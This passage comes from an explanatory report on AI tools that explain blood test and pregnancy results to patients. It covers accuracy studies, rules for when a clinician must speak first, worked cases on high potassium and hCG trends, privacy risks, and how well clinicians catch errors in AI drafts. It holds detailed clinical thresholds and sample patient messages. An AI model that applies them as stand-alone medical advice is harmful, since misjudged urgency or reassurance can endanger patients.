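Stanford clinicians estimated that the tool saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, though individual estimates ranged from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost. Memorial Hermann's figure for a different tool was nine seconds. Nobody timed the Stanford clinicians, so a clinic shouldn't count on saving a minute per result.

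The last row of the table may matter more to patients than the time saved. One clinician admitted to often sending no comment on the kinds of results that the drafts now covered. Patients who previously received nothing would benefit from a plain comment, even if it took just as long to write. But another clinician used the tool less because patients replied to its explanations with more questions, the opposite of what Memorial Hermann reported.

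### How accurate the explanations are

The Stanford survey reports what clinicians thought of the drafts but doesn't give an error rate. Other studies have mixed results, partly because each compares AI with something different.

He and colleagues cite work by a European federation of laboratory specialists, which found that ChatGPT could give superficial or even incorrect answers to questions about laboratory results and was unfit for diagnosis. They also cite their own earlier study, in which GPT-4 answered patients' laboratory questions more accurately and safely than other patients had on sites such as Yahoo! Answers. These findings are compatible because a model can answer better than strangers on the internet and still fall short of a laboratory specialist's standard.

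Studies of written medical reports are more encouraging. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading ChatGPT-simplified reports, compared with 62.2% after reading the originals. Understanding of MRI reports rose from 53.7% to 80.3%. For pathology reports, which often contain a cancer diagnosis, the increase from 51.3% to 61.2% was smaller and may have been due to chance.

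KFF Health News reports that researchers in Colorado had ChatGPT summarise 30 radiology reports and asked four patients about the summaries. In 108 of 118 responses, the patients said that the summary made details clearer, but a few responses showed that it had left the patient more confused. ChatGPT also sometimes gave a finding too much or too little emphasis, which can mislead a patient even when every statement in the summary is true.

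None of this applies directly to blood tests. A radiology report already includes a specialist's conclusion, so the model only has to put it into simpler words. A laboratory report often consists of numbers, ranges and flags, so a model explaining it has to interpret the results itself, and its interpretation can be wrong even when the writing is clear.

These studies also used models that developers have since replaced several times, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer factual mistakes about laboratory tests, but they may still fail to ask about a patient's medicines, as models did in the 2026 tests of follow-up questions.

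A clinic can measure its system's accuracy before patients see it by running the software on several hundred past results and having clinicians compare each explanation with what the patient's doctor eventually decided. The clinicians should count false reassurance, needless alarm and missing results separately. The sample has to be fairly large because, even if reviewers find no serious errors in 300 explanations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a health system that sent 55,000 such messages would send about 550 with serious errors. The sample should also include plenty of patients with changing results, because a system can score very well on normal results alone.

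### Giving patients questions to ask

He and colleagues tested an alternative in which the AI writes questions for patients to ask their doctor, and the doctor does the explaining. They gave the laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines of nine older patients to two models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.2 that can run on a hospital's own computers. Three family physicians rated the questions over three rounds, and the team improved the models' instructions after each round. The models wrote 486 questions in all.

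Another 134 adults with long-term conditions read some of GPT-4o's questions alongside an invented patient's results. Of the 30 questions, 25 received an average rating of at least 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to understand, and 19 did so for usefulness. The doctors tended to rate the small model's questions higher for importance and for their own willingness to answer them, but those questions also varied more in clinical appropriateness. He and colleagues conclude that a clinician should still review the questions before patients see them.

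AI can help patients write questions about their results without interpreting the results for them. For example, "My creatinine went up since last year. Should we repeat the test?" mentions a change without telling the patient what it means. Some patients already use chatbots this way. One patient, Judith Miller, said that Claude helped her organise her questions.

Questions can still imply an opinion about the results. "Are my kidneys failing?" will frighten a patient as much as a bad explanation, and a list that covers cholesterol but leaves out creatinine implies that the creatinine is fine. The method also assumes that the patient will speak to a doctor soon. It suits results that can wait for a booked appointment, but sending a patient with a critical potassium level a list of questions for next month's visit would be dangerous.

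According to the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, patients often ask for a summary that states clearly whether a value is in the healthy range and what it means. A clinic can safely use software to report whether the value is in range, but explaining what it means requires a clinician's judgement, given either in advance or after the result arrives.

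### Who should speak first

The table sets out a workable way to divide the work for adults outside hospital. Pregnancy tests need separate rules. In the table, "first" means the first explanation, since the result may already be on the portal.

| Result | Who speaks first | Channel | What the AI may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and stable, such as a thyroid test in range on an unchanged dose | The AI, under a rule that the doctors have written for that test | Portal message, or a letter for patients who don't use the portal | The doctors' approved text and the date of the next test |
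| Mildly abnormal, such as a sodium one point low, as it was last year | The AI gives the facts, and a clinician comments within a few days | Portal message | The value, the range, the earlier values and when to expect the comment. It doesn't call the result harmless |
| Newly abnormal, or much changed within the range, such as the creatinine above | A clinician, on the same or next working day | Telephone if the patient must act, otherwise a portal message | Until then, that a clinician is reviewing the result. Afterwards, the clinician's own explanation |
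| Critical, such as a potassium of 6.2 | A clinician, immediately | Telephone | Only fixed emergency instructions, with a number to ring |
| Sensitive, such as a positive HIV test or a new cancer | A clinician, preferably one the patient knows | In person, or by telephone or video | Nothing about the finding until the conversation has taken place. Afterwards, general information and the clinician's own words |

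The first row is the only one in which software interprets a result without a clinician looking at it that day. If the doctors have no agreed rule for a test, its normal results belong in the second row. A normal result also doesn't belong in the first row if the patient reports symptoms, because a normal blood count, for example, doesn't explain why somebody has lost ten kilograms.

When a result is mildly abnormal, software is better used to show patients their earlier values than to tell them there is nothing to worry about. Clinics will be tempted to delegate that reassurance because such results are numerous and usually harmless, but the software may not have the facts needed to give it. A message such as "Your sodium was 134 today and 134 last March" is often reassuring by itself, and the patient can verify it.

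Sensitive results are difficult in most states because the clinic can't simply withhold them. When ordering the test, the doctor should ask whether the patient wants to see the result immediately or hear it from a person first, and record the answer where the portal will apply it. Even if the patient chooses immediate release, the assistant should decline to interpret the finding and offer a call. If a patient reads "adenocarcinoma" on a Saturday and asks the assistant what it means, the assistant can give the dictionary definition, a type of cancer. Questions about how far the disease has spread or how long the patient will live must go to a clinician, so the clinic needs one available at the weekend.

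A clinic that replaces its telephone calls with portal messages will stop reaching the patients who never open them, so it has to find out who has received each message. Richwine and colleagues found that 71% of college-educated patients had seen results before hearing from a clinician, compared with 31% of those who hadn't finished high school. The *Scoping Review* from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a study of more than 40,000 cancer patients in which a third of Black patients had viewed at least one result on the portal over five years, compared with more than half of White and Asian patients.

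### A potassium of 6.2

Suppose a 67-year-old man has a routine blood test because he takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. On Friday evening, his patient portal shows a potassium level of 6.2 mmol/L, above the usual range of about 3.5 to 5.0. Many laboratories treat a value above 6 as critical and would phone a clinician.

The potassium result may be wrong. Red blood cells hold more than 20 times as much potassium as the fluid around them. If cells burst while someone is drawing or transporting the sample, potassium leaks out and the laboratory's measurement is too high. The patient's real level could be 4.3.

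The high potassium result may also be correct. Lisinopril makes the kidneys keep more potassium, especially if they are already working poorly. A high level can disturb the heart's rhythm and even stop the heart, sometimes with no earlier symptoms. Some common blood pressure drugs lower potassium instead, so it matters which one the patient takes.

| What the clinician checks | Suggests a damaged sample | Suggests a true emergency |
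|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's note on the sample | Burst red cells | No damage found |
| Creatinine | Unchanged | Risen |
| Earlier potassium on the same drug | Normal | Already climbing |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | Normal | Changes typical of high potassium |
| Repeat blood test | Normal | Still high |

Only the repeat test can show whether the patient's potassium is really high. A damaged sample hides the true value, so it doesn't prove that the potassium is normal, and a normal tracing doesn't rule out a dangerous level. A language model could read the first three rows from the record and produce a convincing estimate of which explanation is more likely, but that estimate shouldn't reach the patient. Even if nine in ten such results came from damaged samples, an assistant that reassured everyone might leave the tenth person at home with a dangerous heart rhythm.

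An unsafe message might read:

> "Your potassium is 6.2, a little above the usual range. This often happens when a sample is damaged on its way to the laboratory, and lisinopril can also raise potassium. Your doctor will go over it at your next visit."

The message's medical statements are true, except for "a little". But it gives the harmless explanation first, presents the drug as reassuring when it is a reason to act, and lets the man wait for weeks. Adding "stop taking your lisinopril until then" would make the message worse, because only a clinician should decide that, and the man might believe that stopping the tablets had dealt with the problem.

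A safe message might read:

> "Your potassium result needs medical attention tonight, even if you feel well. A clinician is ringing you now. If nobody has reached you by 7:10, call the number below. If you have chest pain, a fluttering heartbeat or new weakness, or if you feel faint, call an ambulance. Please don't wait for a reply here."

As soon as a result posts, a simple rule should send this fixed text to any outpatient whose potassium exceeds the limit doctors have set. If the patient types "Could it be a mistake?", the assistant should repeat the instructions and connect him to a clinician by phone. Because the clinician can make sure he still gets the repeat test and heart tracing, she can also tell him that the result may well be a false alarm.

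The message is honest only if a clinician really is calling. A clinic with nobody on call on Friday evenings should instead text the patient to go straight to an emergency department.

If the repeat test shows 4.3, the clinician might write that the first sample was damaged and that the patient should keep taking his tablets. The assistant can then repeat that comment whenever he asks about the 6.2 in his record.

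## Delivering pregnancy results

How a clinic should respond to a positive pregnancy test depends on the patient, since one woman may have hoped for it through three years of treatment and another may have dreaded it for a week. A potassium of 6.2, by contrast, calls for the same urgent response whoever the patient is. Software can report a positive pregnancy test without error, but deciding what to say next requires judgement and knowledge of the patient, very little of which the clinic can get from the test.

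### What a positive test leaves out

A pregnancy test detects hCG (human chorionic gonadotropin), a hormone that the body produces once an embryo has implanted, but it doesn't show where the embryo is. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo has implanted outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube, which can burst and cause fatal bleeding. *Tubal Ectopic Pregnancy* (2018), a bulletin from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, puts the rate of ectopic pregnancy at about 2% of reported pregnancies. Among women who go to an emergency department with bleeding or abdominal pain in the first trimester, the rate can be as high as 18%.

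A clinic can't find these patients by searching the record for risk factors, since half of women with an ectopic pregnancy have none. If a woman with an intrauterine device (a coil) conceives, the chance that the pregnancy is ectopic may be as high as 53%, according to ACOG. Her overall risk of ectopic pregnancy is still lower than that of a woman who uses no contraception, because she is so unlikely to conceive. If she tests positive, she should get a phone call the same day, even if she feels well.

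The next step also depends on whether the woman wants the pregnancy. If a scan can't locate it, and she is stable and hopes to continue, ACOG recommends repeating the scan, the blood test or both before any treatment. Methotrexate, the drug that treats ectopic pregnancy, can end or damage a healthy one. A woman who doesn't want to continue may prefer a faster answer, which a doctor can often get by emptying the womb and looking for pregnancy tissue. Goldberg, Qasba and White report in *Management of undesired pregnancy of unknown location and abortion* that 4% to 8% of patients who seek an abortion and whose pregnancy a scan can't locate have an ectopic pregnancy. They recommend using clinical judgement to assess that risk.

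The record rarely shows whether a patient wants to be pregnant, and a note that she was "trying to conceive" may be two years old and from a previous relationship. Presenting a negative result as good or bad news is no safer than doing so with a positive one, because "Good news, you're not pregnant" is a terrible message for a patient who hoped she was.

### What software can say about each test

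| Test | What software may convey | What a clinician must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Urine test | Whether the test detected hCG, and the date of the sample | Whether a negative test came too early, and what to do after a positive one |
| Single blood hCG | The number, the unit and the date | Whether the patient is pregnant if the value is very low, and whether a pregnancy is developing |
| Repeated blood hCG | Both numbers, with dates and times | Whether the change is normal |
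| Blood hCG after fertility treatment | The number, if the patient has chosen to read it before a call | Whether the treatment has worked |
| Prenatal screening | That the report is ready; for a low-chance result, the doctors' approved text | What a high-chance result means and whether to have a diagnostic test |

Wording matters even for the urine test, because a woman who tests several days before her period is due may be pregnant and still get a negative result. Larraín and Caradeux (2024), two obstetricians in Chile, explain in their review *β-Human Chorionic Gonadotropin Dynamics in Early Gestational Events* that urine tests detect the pregnancy hormone hCG from about 20 to 25 international units per litre (IU/L), while blood tests can detect less than 10. The level in the blood is usually 50 to 100 when a period is due. Telling her "Tuesday's test did not detect the pregnancy hormone"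 is accurate, but "You are not pregnant" goes beyond the result, and she may drink alcohol or take a medicine because of it.

A very low blood hCG value may not show whether a patient is pregnant. According to the review *hCG*, the normal upper limit is 3 IU/L in women who still have periods and can reach 6 around the menopause, because the pituitary gland also makes a little of the hormone. Differences between laboratory methods have produced readings as high as 16 in women who weren't pregnant. A result of 8 could therefore come from a pregnancy a few days old, a pregnancy that is already failing, or no pregnancy at all. Higher values indicate pregnancy more clearly, but ACOG is firm that a single measurement can't establish whether the pregnancy is viable or where it is located.

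After fertility treatment, the patient knows when the result is due and may be refreshing the portal. *hCG* reports a median hCG level of 126 IU/L in viable pregnancies 12 days after doctors place an embryo in the womb, and links values below 76 to early loss. If software labels a result of 60 "positive", as any home test would, she may tell her family about a pregnancy that her doctor expects to fail. Many patients also receive an hCG injection before egg collection, and traces of it can make an early test positive. Larraín and Caradeux add that ovarian hyperstimulation, an overreaction to fertility drugs that moves fluid out of the bloodstream, can make readings unreliable.

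Even when a scan shows a pregnancy in the womb, an IVF patient may also have one outside it. ACOG estimates that this happens in as many as 1 in 100 women who conceive through IVF, compared with at most 1 in 4,000 who conceive naturally. The fertility team should phone the patient with her results the same day unless she has asked for a different arrangement.

### From 400 to 520 in two days

Suppose a woman in early pregnancy has light bleeding, and her doctor orders two hCG blood tests 48 hours apart. The first result is 400 and the second is 520, and the laboratory marks both as positive. A language model could truthfully tell her that both tests were positive and that her level is rising, and she would be relieved.

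Her hCG rose from 400 to 520, or 30%. When the first value is below 1,500, ACOG gives a minimum rise of 49% over 48 hours, which would have taken her to 596. hCG rises faster than this minimum in 99% of normal pregnancies, so a slower rise raises concern about a miscarriage or an ectopic pregnancy. The threshold is still current, judging by the status of the bulletin. SASGOG (2024), a society of academic gynaecologists, notes that ACOG reaffirmed the version that replaced it in 2025.

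Doctors use several other figures, and they answer slightly different questions.

| Benchmark | Rise in 48 hours | Second value, starting from 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional "doubling" rule | At least 66% | 664 |
| British guidance: pregnancy in the womb is likely | More than 63% | More than 652 |
| ACOG minimum for a first value below 1,500 | 49% | 596 |
| Cautious cut-off that protects more wanted pregnancies | 35% | 540 |
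| Slowest rise among IVF pregnancies that ended in a live birth | 30% | 520 |

The first figure is the one patients are most likely to have read, and a model may well repeat it. Larraín and Caradeux trace it to a study of only 20 women. They also supply the last two rows, and the final one matches this patient exactly. Her result is worrying but inconclusive, so nobody should tell her that she has lost the pregnancy.

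The British figure of 63% comes from Primary Care Notebook's *Human chorionic gonadotrophin (HCG) measurements in women with pregnancy of unknown location*, which says that doctors can't exclude an ectopic pregnancy even after a larger rise. A rise of 55% would exceed the American minimum but not the British threshold for telling a woman that her pregnancy is probably developing in the womb, so a vendor that sells the same software in both countries can't use one rule. A British clinic should check the figure in NICE's *Ectopic pregnancy and miscarriage* (2019), the national guideline for England, last revised in June 2026, before anybody programs it.

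ACOG's minimum also varies with the first value. It falls to 40% when that value is between 1,500 and 3,000 and to 33% above 3,000, so a single cut-off would misclassify some patients even within one country.

Before anyone interprets the 30% rise, someone should check when the samples were drawn and which laboratory tested them. Software is good at this. If the nurse drew the samples 24 hours apart instead of 48, the rise is acceptable, because the minimum Larraín and Caradeux give for one day is 24%. If two laboratories did the tests, the difference between their methods might fully explain the low rise. The review puts that variation at roughly 15%. If the second laboratory read 15% low, the true second value would be 520 ÷ 0.85, or about 612, a rise of 53%.

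An immediate scan probably won't show whether the pregnancy is healthy or ectopic. *Association of HCG Level with Ultrasound Visualization of the Gestational Sac* studied early pregnancies at a Los Angeles hospital. For those that led to a live birth, its model predicted that a scan would show the sac around the embryo in half at an hCG of 979, and in 99% only at 3,994. At 520, a doctor would expect the womb to look empty in many healthy pregnancies as well as in ectopic ones.

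When a woman's pregnancy has not been located, the doctor will probably repeat the blood test and ask closely about symptoms in the meantime. *NICE Guidance*, a summary of the British recommendations, states that symptoms are more important than hCG results. ACOG warns that a fallopian tube can rupture even when hCG is falling or very low, which also rules out sending these women an automatic message such as "your levels are coming down as expected."

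If the portal releases the second result before anyone has called her, a fixed message could accompany it:

> "Your hCG was 400 on Monday and 520 today. A clinician needs to explain this change and will ring you this afternoon. If you have pain in your abdomen or shoulder, heavier bleeding, or feel faint, go to an emergency department now. Please don't wait for our call."

The message leaves out "positive" and "rising" because both words, though correct, would mislead the patient. If she asks the assistant whether the baby is all right, it should say it can't answer and transfer her to a person.

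### A positive screening result that is wrong half the time

Prenatal screening estimates the chance that a fetus has a particular condition, such as Down syndrome. Newer tests examine fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood. Even when these tests are very accurate, a positive result can be as likely to be wrong as right.

Take a test with 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of affected pregnancies, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of unaffected ones. Suppose the condition affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000. Of 100,000 pregnancies, 100 are affected and the test flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are unaffected, but it also flags 0.1% of those, or about 100. The chance that a positive result is right is:

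99 ÷ (99 + 99.9) ≈ 0.50

A patient who gets a positive result and reads that the test is "99% accurate" will conclude that her baby almost certainly has the condition, when the odds can be about even. The rarer the condition, the less likely a positive result is to be correct.

| How common the condition is | Correct positives per 100,000 | False positives per 100,000 | Chance that a positive is right |
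|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 99 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A screening panel may cover several conditions, and a positive result for a very rare one is more likely to be false. An assistant that explains every positive result in the same words will therefore frighten patients unnecessarily, most often about the rarest conditions. Down syndrome becomes more common as mothers get older, so the same positive result is more likely to be correct at 42 than at 25.

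A high-chance result should come from a doctor or genetic counsellor, who can explain the odds for this patient and offer a diagnostic test such as amniocentesis, which examines cells from the fluid around the fetus. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2022 that some patients had ended pregnancies based on screening alone.

Low-chance results are much easier to delegate. In the example, only one of nearly 100,000 negative results misses an affected pregnancy, and the doctors can approve a standard text in advance. The text should name the conditions that the test covered and not say "your baby is healthy", which no screening test can establish. The assistant also needs a record of what the parents don't want to be told. These reports often include the sex of the fetus, and a model that summarises the whole document will disclose it, which could spoil the surprise or cause more serious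 harm in a family that would not welcome a girl.

### A pregnancy inferred from symptoms

A July 2026 Tom's Guide article, *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, described a more basic error. The journalist Amanda Caswell entered her symptoms: irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. ChatGPT Health replied that she was likely in her first trimester. She is perimenopausal (approaching menopause), and her husband has had a vasectomy. Caswell blames the software for matching a pattern of symptoms to a diagnosis.

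This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often the product makes such mistakes. Missed periods and exhaustion are a good reason to ask a patient whether she could be pregnant, as the physician in the Dartmouth example asked the woman with nausea, but they are not enough to tell her that she is.

Access to a medical record might not have prevented the error. nextpit's *ChatGPT* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave ChatGPT Health years of his data. The tool repeatedly failed to retain his age and gender between chats, and sometimes left recent blood results out of its analysis even though it had access to them.

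A clinic can prevent this mistake by allowing its assistant to refer to a patient as pregnant only if a clinician has confirmed the pregnancy and the record still lists it as current. The second condition is for patients who have miscarried. If nobody updates the record, the assistant may keep sending them cheerful messages about a baby's growth for months.

### Evidence from neighbouring services

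Clinics can learn from several services that do related work, such as answering pregnant women's questions. The evidence from these services is indirect, because telling a woman that she is pregnant is a different task.

The largest such service is PROMPTS, a text-message service for women who attend public clinics in Kenya. Jacaranda Health, the nonprofit that runs it, began by sending appointment reminders, and patients started to write back. WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that PROMPTS now receives 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect. It works on any basic phone and is free for patients. The AI flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent. These go straight to a nurse instead of getting an automated reply, and the nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her.

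That comes to roughly 1,050 urgent messages a day for a team of 18 nurses working around the clock. If they worked equal eight-hour shifts and never took a day off, six would be on duty at a time, and each would have about eight minutes per urgent message. They also audit the AI's other answers, so they have little spare time. The service costs about $2 per user for the pregnancy and the year after birth, so the staffing is cheap by American standards.

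Oversight appears to have loosened as PROMPTS grew. According to Pulse Kenya's *SMS service launched to help expectant women*, when the service received 3,000 inquiries a day, staff checked each of the AI's prepared replies before it went out. Jacaranda's co-founder, Nick Pearson, said then that the AI was right about 95% of the time and that this wasn't good enough when a life might be at stake. At today's volume, a 5% error rate would mean 750 wrong replies a day. The current system is presumably more accurate, but WXXI News gives no error rate.

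The most important missing figure is how many urgent messages the AI treats as routine. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a researcher at Virginia Tech, raises the question in the article, but nobody answers it. Supporters describe women who recognised pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, with the help of PROMPTS, but those stories come from a health coalition to which Jacaranda belongs.

General chatbots have a weaker record on pregnancy questions, although the evidence comes from ChatGPT 3.0, which is several generations out of date. Healio's *ChatGPT ‘should be used with caution’ for common pregnancy questions* (2025) covers a test in which 27% of 84 answers contained misinformation and rewording a question could change the answer.

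Genetics clinics have gone further in letting software talk to patients about tests. In BRIDGE, a randomised trial at two American health systems, a chatbot gave patients the education about inherited cancer risk that a genetic counsellor would normally provide before a test. Similar shares of patients completed that step and went on to testing with the chatbot as with a counsellor. The trial supports using software to prepare patients for a result more strongly than using it to deliver the result, and in the survey of hereditary cancer testing a quarter of patients had wanted a provider to release the result.

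Many sexual health clinics already text negative results and have a nurse phone patients about serious positive ones. This works because nearly everyone hopes for a negative result on a chlamydia or HIV test. A clinic can't use the same rule for pregnancy tests because neither result is good news for everyone. It has to find out beforehand which result each patient would want to hear from a person.

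### Who else may see the message

For most tests, a notification saying "Your result is ready" is harmless, but "Your pregnancy test result is ready" on the lock screen of a phone that a woman shares with her partner or mother reveals that she took the test. The notification should say only that she has a new message from the clinic, and should omit the clinic's name if it would reveal the subject.

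Portal accounts can also reveal results to other people in ways that are harder to notice. A partner may know the password, and parents often have authorised access to a teenager's record. In many American states a minor can consent to pregnancy care herself. Federal privacy law then generally lets her control the information, but state law may still give her parents access. The portal's settings have to reflect these laws before the laboratory posts the result. An insurer's statement can also reach the parent who holds the policy, whatever the clinic has done.

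A coercive partner may read a patient's messages, answer them in her name, or become violent over a pregnancy or a plan to end one. Staff should ask about this when she is alone. A violent partner who reads the portal could plausibly justify delaying a result under the harm exception, but the clinician should still tell the patient the result in some safer way.

American abortion law adds another danger. About a dozen states have banned nearly all abortions since the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right in 2022. Most bans penalize providers, but an investigator may want records showing when a pregnancy began and ended. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows a clinic to hand over such records without the patient's consent in response to a court order and, under certain conditions, a subpoena.

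In 2024 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule barring clinics from disclosing records for use in investigating someone over reproductive care that was lawful where she received it. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down nearly all of the rule nationwide in *Purl v. HHS*, leaving clinics under HIPAA's ordinary provisions. Some states have passed shield laws, so a clinic needs local legal advice, particularly if it treats patients from other states.

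A chat transcript can reveal much more than a laboratory value, because a frightened patient may type out what she is thinking of doing. A court could still obtain the logs even if the clinic keeps them outside the legal medical record, as Sutter Health does. If she asks a consumer chatbot instead, HIPAA doesn't apply, as nextpit points out about ChatGPT Health. A clinic therefore should not have its software ask whether a pregnancy is wanted. A neutrally worded result doesn't depend on the answer, and a clinician can ask in conversation.

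### A protocol for pregnancy results

1. **Ask before the test.** While the patient is alone, staff ask how she wants to receive the result, at what time of day, and whether anyone else sees her phone or portal. They also ask whether she would like a person to tell her if the test is positive, if it is negative, or in either case. As with other sensitive results, the answers go into the portal's release settings.

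2. **Verify identity with something private.** A partner or parent knows her name and date of birth. She can choose a code word at the visit, or log in with a second step that goes to a device only she uses. An automated caller should say nothing about the reason for the call until she has passed the check, and should leave no details on voicemail.

3. **Use neutral, fixed wording.** A positive urine test might read: "Your test on 4 May detected hCG, the pregnancy hormone. It doesn't show how the pregnancy is developing or where it is. You can speak to a nurse now about what you'd like to do next." There are no congratulations and no condolences, and nothing about "your baby". The message for a negative test follows the same pattern and says when to repeat the test if her period doesn't come.

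4. **Offer a person at once.** The message should contain a number that somebody answers, and a clinic without cover at night should release results in the daytime for patients who agree to wait. Repeated blood tests, results after fertility treatment and high-chance screening results should start with a call from a clinician, unless the patient has asked to read them first.

5. **Escalate pain or bleeding by rule.** Any mention of abdominal or shoulder pain, bleeding, fainting or dizziness should bring up emergency instructions and alert a clinician, whatever the hCG value. The language model shouldn't decide whether the bleeding sounds light enough to wait. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, the cases that it failed to send to an emergency department included a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis who was close to respiratory failure, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad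 medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A woman who has just had a positive test may mention a dull ache on one side as an afterthought, below a question about vitamins.

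## Reviewing the AI's messages and handing over to a person

Nearly every safeguard described so far relies on a clinician to read a draft, watch a chat or answer an alert. These safeguards protect the patient only if the clinician notices the AI's mistake and somebody is there when the alert arrives.

### Three forms of oversight

Only review before sending can keep an error from reaching the patient. It also takes far less clinician time than live monitoring, though more than an audit afterwards. Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 exchanges a month, and a clinician needs one minute to read a draft, ten to watch a chat and five to audit a transcript.

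| | Clinician time a month | Best at catching | Likely to miss | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | 167 hours | Wrong statements in the draft | Questions and warnings that the draft leaves out | Single messages that can wait, such as a comment on an abnormal result |
| Live monitoring, one clinician per chat | 1,667 hours | Emergencies and distress as they emerge | Errors that look plausible at reading speed | Trials, and the first weeks of a new system |
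| Audit of a 5% sample | 42 hours | Faults that recur in many messages | Nearly every individual error | Low-risk exchanges |

Live monitoring takes so many staff hours because one clinician watches one conversation, as in the Boston study of AMIE. A nurse who watched eight chats at once would need only about 208 hours, but she might be reading one chat while another went wrong. Before relying on this arrangement, the clinic could have staff pose as patients, mention chest pain halfway through a quiet chat and time how long she takes to react.

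Review before sending doesn't suit a live conversation, because the patient expects an answer within seconds. A clinic that wants a chatbot to talk freely has to choose between the other two forms.

A random audit is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a badly written rule spoils 2% of messages, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. If a fault affects one message in 5,000, the same sample has only a 4% chance of finding it. Auditors should therefore also read the AI's conversations with every patient who went to an emergency department within the following week. Knowing that a patient had a blood clot, for example, may help an auditor spot a fault in a transcript that otherwise reads well.

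### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Clinics often assume that a message is safe once a doctor has approved it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation with 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. The doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts that answered common portal messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

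- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic reply about stomach viruses to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught and corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

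These percentages also show that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A clinic therefore can't use the share of edited drafts as proof that its doctors are reading carefully.

The study was small and involved no real patients. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. Faulty drafts were also common, at four in 18. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors might do even worse in a clinic where errors are rarer.

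If one draft in 100 has a serious error and doctors miss 65% of those errors, 65 of every 10,000 messages will reach patients with a serious error. Review would still be useful, but it would prevent only about a third of the harm.

Training alone is unlikely to stop reviewers from accepting the AI's mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial of doctors who had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they were given incorrect AI recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

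### Where review does help

Reviewers can remove many errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites work in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, these errors are often easier to spot than errors in a fluent reply, because a misheard word may make no sense in its sentence.

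Doctors also filter out many bad drafts by not using them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined 1,570 real patient messages at Stanford, each with an AI draft. Clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Incomplete answers, wrong names and data from another patient's chart were less common in the drafts they used.

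A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. They included failing to send the patient to more urgent care and leaving out advice on when to seek help. The differences were about one percentage point or less, so one or two messages could account for them, and an AI checker rather than a doctor labelled the errors. But the pattern is plausible, since a doctor will notice the wrong name in a letter more easily than a missing sentence about chest pain.

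*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This doesn't clearly support the idea that omissions are harder for people to catch, but the study included only two errors of each kind, too few to settle the question.

### Whether drafts save time

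A clinic that wants careful review has to give doctors time for it, and AI drafts save less time than vendors' figures suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three live trials, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, and the 17.5% later rose to 35.8% when nurses joined. In one trial, the time clinicians spent reading and writing messages did not change, although they reported less workload and exhaustion. In another, clinicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages.

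*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and similarly finds that clinicians rarely used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and saved time in some studies but not in others.

The saving of about 20 seconds NYU Tandon reported comes from a larger study of more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. But clinicians could choose whether to start from the draft, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They may have chosen it for messages that were quicker to answer anyway. Dartmouth warns that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves.

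Better models may change this. In the *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, clinicians rated how much editing AI drafts needed on a four-point scale. Epic's drafts scored 2.38, while those from two newer systems scored 1.46 and 1.41. But nobody timed the editing, and the comparison doesn't establish that the drafts were safe.

Doctors save the most time with an AI draft by sending it unread. If a clinic's response times fall sharply after it introduces drafts, its managers should check whether doctors are still reviewing them before treating the faster responses as an improvement.

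### Making review real

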